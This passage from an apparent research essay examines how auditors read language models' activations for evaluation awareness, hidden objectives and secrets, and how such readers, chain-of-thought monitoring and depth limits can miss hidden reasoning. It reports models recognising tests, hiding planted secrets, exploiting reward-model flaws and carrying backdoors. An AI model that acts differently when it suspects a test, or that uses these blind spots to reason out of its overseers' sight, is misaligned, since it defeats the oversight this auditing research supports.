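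Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. This shows that the grader could classify descriptions, but the descriptions themselves could still be false. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness of being tested. GPQA is a well-known set of difficult science questions for testing models, but a model might recognise the style without representing that it was being tested.

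### Three checks and a shared weakness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed when it should, partly by comparing evaluations with real use. They also included real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass safeguards, because these cover similar subjects to alignment tests. The method flagged few of those either, so the NLA probably wasn't reacting only to unpleasant topics.

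As a second check, the researchers steered the model. They subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested, then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model worked through six evaluations. Adding it increased the share of flagged transcripts on all six, and subtracting it reduced the share. But the NLA reads the same activations that the researchers altered, so it may have detected only what they had put in. More convincingly, stronger steering away from "test" in a separate set of runs also changed the model's behaviour, making it write less often that it suspected a test.

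For the third check, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that the NLA may be detecting benchmark formatting instead, and their objection applies to all three checks. Benchmark questions usually have this formatting, real conversations usually don't, and the rewriting removes it. The steering vector might also encode it if the model tends to associate prompts about testing with artificial text.

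The objection is right about what these checks can distinguish, and the grader's treatment of "GPQA-style" makes it more serious. A better test would use real messages that look artificial, such as an exam question pasted in by a student, along with realistic messages containing one clue that they come from a test. If the NLA flagged the exam-like messages but not the ones with the clue, it would be detecting style.

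A second reader, the J-lens, gives some support to the NLA's readings. Gurnee and colleagues took about 94,000 positions from audits of Opus 4.6, 198 of which an NLA had flagged for signs of testing, and scored the activations by how strongly the J-lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over a hundred unrelated words. A flagged position scored higher than an unflagged one 85% of the time, and the score moved in the expected direction under steering and realistic rewriting. The J-lens contains no language model that could make things up, so the agreement makes it less likely that the NLA invented the signs of testing. However, the two readers would also agree if the state they detected was only an impression of artificiality.

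Grading one reader against another can also hide errors. The J-lens team gave an auditing agent 18 claims about Opus 4.6's internal results and graded its answers against conclusions that mostly rested on NLA descriptions. One claim was that the model represented a user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The agent found no Russian words in the J-lens readout at those positions, answered that the claim was false, and lost points. The J-lens may have missed something, since the agent could see only one layer, but the NLA could also have been wrong.

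The test of the staged blackmail scenario offers a rare case with a partly known answer, because there the model often writes that it suspects a test. The NLA measure came out *lower* than the rate at which the model said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. Suppose that suspicion shows at 1% of the tokens and the NLA never misses it. Fifty random tokens will then include at least one of them with probability

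1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

so the method would overlook about 60% of such transcripts. Sampling doesn't explain everything, however. The NLA's descriptions showed no awareness even at tokens right next to the sentence in which the model stated its suspicion. The researchers therefore treat the measure as a way to compare evaluations, not as an estimate of how often the model suspects a test.

### What a flag is worth

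Checking many tokens makes it easier to catch a brief signal but also produces more false alarms. Suppose a reader wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens, and that its errors on different tokens are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm among 50 tokens is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. With 500 tokens it would be 39%. Errors in a real conversation tend to cluster, because its tokens share a topic. Clustering spreads the same number of false flags over fewer conversations, so 5% is roughly the worst case for 50 tokens. An auditor who compares two sets of transcripts should take the same number of tokens from each, or the set with more tokens will look more suspicious for that reason alone.

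The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the property is. Suppose that a method detects 80% of aware transcripts, wrongly flags 4% of the others, and that 1% of all transcripts are aware. The 4% matches the Claude Code comparison, but the other two figures are assumptions. Among 10,000 transcripts:

- 100 are aware, and the method flags 80 of them;
- 9,900 are not aware, and the method flags 396 of them.

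That makes 476 flags, of which 80 (about 17%) are true. If the model were aware of being tested in half of the transcripts, as might happen on an obviously artificial test, 95% of the same reader's flags would be true.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the reader's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 64 of the 80 true flags and about 16 of the 396 false ones, so 80% of the confirmed flags would be true. The NLA and the J-lens aren't independent in this way, because they read the same activations and the same misleading state could cause errors in both. A search of the training data comes closer to being an independent check.

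Auditors can also work backwards from the share of flagged transcripts to the share that are really aware:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

An evaluation's transcripts might be run through a method that flags 20% of them, including 4% of those in which the model is unaware that it is being tested. The model was then aware in 21% of all the transcripts if the method's sensitivity is 80%, but in 44% if its sensitivity is 40%. No one has a trustworthy figure for the NLA's sensitivity to unstated evaluation awareness. Until someone does, the auditor can report that 20% of transcripts were flagged, but not that the model recognised the test in 20% of them.

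### From planted secrets to ordinary ones

An estimate of the missing sensitivity from a model organism may be too high, because researchers plant secrets with short, narrow training, which can leave unusually clear traces. In an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. The models' activations were then biased towards the secret, which made readings of the secret word "unrealistically effective". The researchers had to add ten times as many unrelated conversations to correct this.

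The contest with 56 models also supports this, since readings helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that how well interpretability methods work on a model organism depends strongly on how researchers trained it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the gains that tools show on implanted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A behaviour that develops over months of mixed training may be spread across many parts of the network, with no single direction or word for a reader to find.

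Some ordinary faults could be easier to find than planted ones. Researchers train model organisms not to confess, but nobody trained early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to conceal why they answered in Russian. The NLA's descriptions led researchers to the faulty training examples. But this is one success that researchers chose to publish, so we can't tell from it how many other readings were unhelpful.

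The published figures for planted secrets probably overstate how well tools that read activations perform, though by an unknown amount. An auditor who wants a sensitivity figure for a particular model should make several organisms from it, using different training methods, and plan around the worst result instead of the average. The auditor should also include copies of the model trained for equally long on harmless material, because the tools may react to any recent training.

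A company needs a separate record for ordinary faults. It could log every hypothesis that its auditors take from a reading, before anyone investigates it, and later note whether training data, code or an intervention confirmed it. A few hundred entries would give the company an error rate for real cases. That rate would cover only hypotheses that can be checked against evidence outside the activations, such as a mistranslated training example. If a model internally represents a prompt as a likely test, that usually leaves no such evidence.

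## What to conclude when nothing is found

An auditor may search a model's activations for signs that it recognised a test and find none. Either the model didn't recognise the test, or the search missed the signs. How far the empty reading should reassure anyone depends on the reader's sensitivity. Suppose the auditor thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance that the model held the result, and that the reader never raises false alarms. With a sensitivity of s, the chance after an empty reading is

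0.2 × (1 − s) / [0.2 × (1 − s) + 0.8]

The chance falls to about 1.5% if s is 0.94, but only to 14% if s is 0.35, in which case the auditor has learned very little.

### Layers and positions

An NLA describes only one layer, so it can miss a result that is present elsewhere in the network. This happened with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave that model nine prompts and applied NLAs to the token just before its reply. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer slightly before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the invented Oxford study. Descriptions from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases, such as the one about chocolate, but never the idea that connected them.

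The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had already found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has no such hint. The same team's NLAs for ordinary Claude models all read a layer two-thirds of the way through, so an auditor who followed that practice would have missed the hidden objective. The result also depended on how long the NLA had been trained. Mentions of reward models spiked about halfway through training and then fell back, and the researchers don't know why.

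The number of token positions to check is easier to plan. To have a 95% chance of detecting a signal that appears at 1% of a reply's tokens, an auditor needs to check about 300 random tokens if the reader never misses the signal, and about 600 if the reader misses it half the time.

### Computation that the J-lens doesn't show

The J-lens covers many layers and positions with little compute, but it misses concepts without a single-token name and doesn't show how the concepts it lists are related. For example, a readout with "threat", "user" and "assistant" doesn't show who threatened whom.

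The more serious gap concerns practised skills. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen kinds of task after removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Even the heaviest removal hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions, judgements of sentiment and grammar, or finding an answer in a passage. Accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero, and performance on translation and analogies fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working.

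A model can therefore do a lot of competent work with little help from the J-space, the part of its activations that a few J-lens vectors can express. The tasks it could still do in the experiment may still use the J-space, since about 25 vectors are typically active and the researchers removed ten. The researchers don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient for safety, because a harmful behaviour reinforced often enough in training might run as automatically as grammar does.

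What the lens shows also depends on the task. Line lengths were missing from the readout while Claude continued a passage, but they appeared when the researchers asked for the length of a line. They appeared most often when the researchers asked for the first letter of that number, which the model could only give by working out the number first. An auditor can use such questions to find out whether a model has access to a piece of information, but not whether the model was using it before anyone asked.

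Methods that describe a model's internal computations in sentences may have a related gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They say the model may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other methods can detect it, and they aren't sure that an NLA would find it.

### An oracle that learned to overlook a word

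Training a reader on the model under audit, so that it gets used to that model's activations, can backfire, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They made 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Half the copies learned to give clues without saying the word, and the other half also learned to refuse direct requests for it. The researchers then trained one activation oracle on each copy's activations and another on the original model's, using the same questions and answers for every oracle.

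The table shows results for the copies that gave clues and had been trained only on secret-word conversations. The results are averages over five situations, including hints, refusals and replies on unrelated topics.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
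| A copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The oracle with the most relevant experience did worst, and its difficulty was specific to the word from its training. When the researchers trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", oracles that had trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and moon oracles did the reverse. With copies that refused direct requests, all the oracles did worse and differed less from each other.

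The word did reach the oracle, since a linear probe on the oracle's own activations at layer 33 could still identify it far more often than chance. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the right answer, which suggests that the oracle had learned to keep the word out of its reply. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to treat the word as background, because the word was present in all of its training activations but the correct answers never mentioned it.

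If that is right, a custom-made oracle would be especially likely to miss a hidden objective that affects the model's activations on every prompt. Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one small model, five words and one training method, so nobody knows how common the problem is. The NLA whose output mentioned reward-model bias had started as a copy of the suspect model, so a tool built from a model can still detect a problem in it. Still, running a second oracle, trained on an earlier version of the model, is an easy precaution.

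### Planting a result to test the search

An auditor can measure what a search would have detected by planting known results and running the search again. The reader, layers, positions and threshold have to stay the same, and whoever grades the readings shouldn't know which cases contain a planted result. The report should give the share of planted results the search found alongside the original null result.

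The simplest way to plant a concept for an audit to find is to tell the model to think about it. When the Anthropic team ran the sentence-copying test with 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the concept appeared among the top five words of the J-lens readout at some point in nearly every trial. This shows the lens was working, but a concept the model has been told to concentrate on is probably much easier to find than one that comes up incidentally.

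Auditors can also add a vector to the activations. They should avoid the vectors that the reader is built from. If someone adds the J-lens vector for "test" and the J-lens then lists "test", the result only confirms the lens's arithmetic. The steering vector that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made from two prompts avoids this problem. When they added it at a tenth of the typical length of an activation, the NLA flagged more transcripts, even on two evaluations where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Repeating this at progressively lower strengths would give a detection limit, the weakest signal that the search can pick up.

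Training a copy of the model to hold the planted result comes closest to a real case but takes the most work. The secret-word experiment is such a check. When the copies were giving hints, the oracle trained on the original model named the exact word 93% of the time. It did worse on copies that had learned to refuse, so an auditor who tested only copies that give hints would overestimate how well the search works. The planted results should include some unrelated to the current prompt, since an auditor is most likely to overlook those.

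A perfect score on a small check still leaves room for misses. If a search finds all 20 planted results, its true miss rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. A usable statement of an empty finding might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> We used an NLA at layer 40 of 60 to describe 300 random tokens from each of 40 replies and found no reference to testing. The same search found 31 of 50 planted references. We did not examine other layers or the user's messages.

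This shows the next auditor where to look and makes it harder for a developer to shorten the finding to "no evaluation awareness". The auditor should also state whether the developer has trained the model against a reader, because that can make the reader's output less informative.

### How much a model can work out without writing

Auditors can also estimate how much a model could have computed without writing it out, because a plan that needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows has to appear partly in the chain of thought.

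In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems if it has to answer at once. It can't even decide whether an arbitrarily long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. If it can write T steps before answering, the same kind of model can solve anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. But the proof concerns inputs that can grow without limit, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular model can solve a particular problem without writing out steps.

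Tests that forbid written reasoning give a more practical answer. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, from December 2025, gave models easy maths problems and made them answer immediately. It reported each model's time horizon, which is how long people need for problems that the model solves half the time. The horizons are rough because Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the human times.

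Redwood Research's larger 2026 study, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, used 43 benchmarks and found that the silent horizon doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject, or grew about 1.9 to 2.8 times a year. The study cites METR's earlier doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning, which is growth of about four times a year, and METR has since measured faster growth. Although most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning, the silent horizon is growing too, so a limit measured on one model is a poor guide to the limit of a model released a year later.

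Success on these benchmarks can partly reflect memory, because some questions ask for facts. Models can also fail at oddly specific tasks. According to a reader's comment on the forum version of the study, GPT-5.5 without written reasoning can't reliably count down while replacing multiples of 7 with another word, even with numbers below 100. A model's average horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether it could have done a particular task.

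A test that forbids written reasoning may also understate what a model can do in a real conversation, where it produces a lot of text unrelated to the hidden task. Researchers imitate this text with filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from one to a hundred. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers to use filler to solve problems they couldn't solve without it, and in late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that some recent commercial models did better at maths when given filler. An auditor should run such tests with and without filler and use the better score.

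### The limit set by the number of layers

Filler tokens give an ordinary transformer more positions to compute at, but they don't let it perform a longer sequence of steps, because information can get from the top layer back to the bottom only through a written token.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations that doesn't pass through anything people can read. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

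depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

Here d is the number of values per position, n is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs, so that adding 8,192 of them takes only 13 rounds. For a model with 80 layers, 8,192 values per position and a 10,000-token conversation, the formula gives

80 × (4 × 13 + 14 + 17) = 6,640

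According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth of more than 17,000, and the figure has barely risen in recent years. Redwood doesn't know the depth of closed models but would be surprised if any were more than twice as deep.

The limit is real but loose, because each of those 6,640 steps can involve thousands of parallel calculations, and many results that matter to an auditor need very few steps. Recognising a test or deciding to fake a bug could easily fit within one pass. The limit is more useful for ruling out long hidden calculations, such as a detailed plan with many interdependent branches. Even then, the measure counts every written token as readable, including tokens in a chain of thought that has become unintelligible or contains a hidden code.

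### Models that reason in vectors

Some designs remove the need to go through text. In COCONUT, a method Meta researchers published in 2024, the model feeds its last activation back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Each step adds a full pass to the chain, so 1,000 steps would raise the depth in the example from 6,640 to 6.64 million. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. Agents that exchanged vectors instead of messages would extend the chain from one model to the next.

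An auditor with white-box access could still read those vectors, but would have to rely on the readings alone, because a step's absence from the text would no longer be evidence that the model hadn't taken it.

Counting the loops per token may not be enough either. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, points to a memory-saving trick in an experimental looped model called Huginn. Attention relies on a cache of values from earlier tokens. Suppose the model loops ten times per token but has only five cache slots, so the sixth loop overwrites what the first loop stored. The first loop on the next token then reads a result from the previous token's sixth loop. Information has moved from late in the computation back to the beginning without becoming text, and this can happen at every token. The depth of the computation then grows with the length of the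 reply, even if the reply is filler.

It is unclear how widely such designs are used. Most published examples are research models, and no leading developer has confirmed that its main commercial model reasons this way. The open model Kimi-K3 uses components that give it more depth per layer than a standard transformer, which Redwood Research considers somewhat concerning. The most debated case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. Redwood says the cause is unknown, but that greater depth would fit the public evidence. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

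Baert tested Astra on long chains of simple assignments, such as "b = b − d", and asked for the final value with no written reasoning. Astra managed chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. But Astra could sometimes guess the result statistically without doing every step. Its lead over the other models fell to about three times on harder versions that blocked the obvious shortcuts.

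This is an informal test by one person, and it doesn't show that Astra has loops or a shared cache. Better training could also teach a model to use the same depth more efficiently. One commenter objected that OpenAI's statements would border on lies if Astra did share its cache in this way. Baert is more convincing on the narrower point that Pachocki didn't specify whether OpenAI measured depth per token or over a whole reply, and that a model can be unusually good at silent arithmetic even if its depth is ordinary. For a closed model, an auditor should ask for the depth over a whole reply and run silent tests.

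### Policies for results nobody can read

When an audit can't read a model's internal results, the most modest policy is to *treat them as unknown*. The auditor records the gap, and nobody may cite the empty reading as evidence of either safety or danger. This is accurate, takes no extra work, and protects developers from accusations that rest on no evidence. But someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and when nobody has to act on an "unknown", people tend to treat it as permission. The policy also gives developers no reason to build better tools for reading internal results.

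Putting the burden of proof on the developer would change that incentive. The developer has the weights, staff and computing power, so it is in the best position to supply the missing evidence. Europe's privacy regulators already take a similar approach when a company claims that its model is anonymous. The objection is that nobody can prove that a network contains no harmful result, so a strict rule would block every large model, while a loose one would reward developers for choosing readers that find nothing. The rule becomes workable if the regulator names the results that matter and the developer must detect a stated share of results that someone else has planted.

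A regulator could instead *require designs that keep results readable*, for example by capping opaque serial depth. Developers can calculate depth before training, while the design is still easy to change, whereas auditors need a finished model to examine its activations. A cap would also preserve written reasoning as a source of evidence that doesn't depend on any reader. But it might forbid much more capable or efficient designs, and developers elsewhere could adopt them anyway. Redwood Research also acknowledges a flaw in its definition of depth, which gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high score because of long but trivial calculations. And a cap wouldn't address results that fit within a single pass, which include most of the examples researchers have found so far.

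Redwood Research wants developers to disclose how far their designs allow hidden reasoning, which is a weaker demand than a cap on depth. Disclosure seems a sensible minimum for every large model, because an outsider can't interpret an empty reading without it. For most uses, it is enough to treat unreadable results as unknown. Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes more sense where a missed result could do serious harm and the developer is relying on the empty reading to justify release. A cap on depth is harder to defend while the leading models appear to stay within the usual range, but it would become much easier to defend if developers began to deploy models that reason mainly in vectors.
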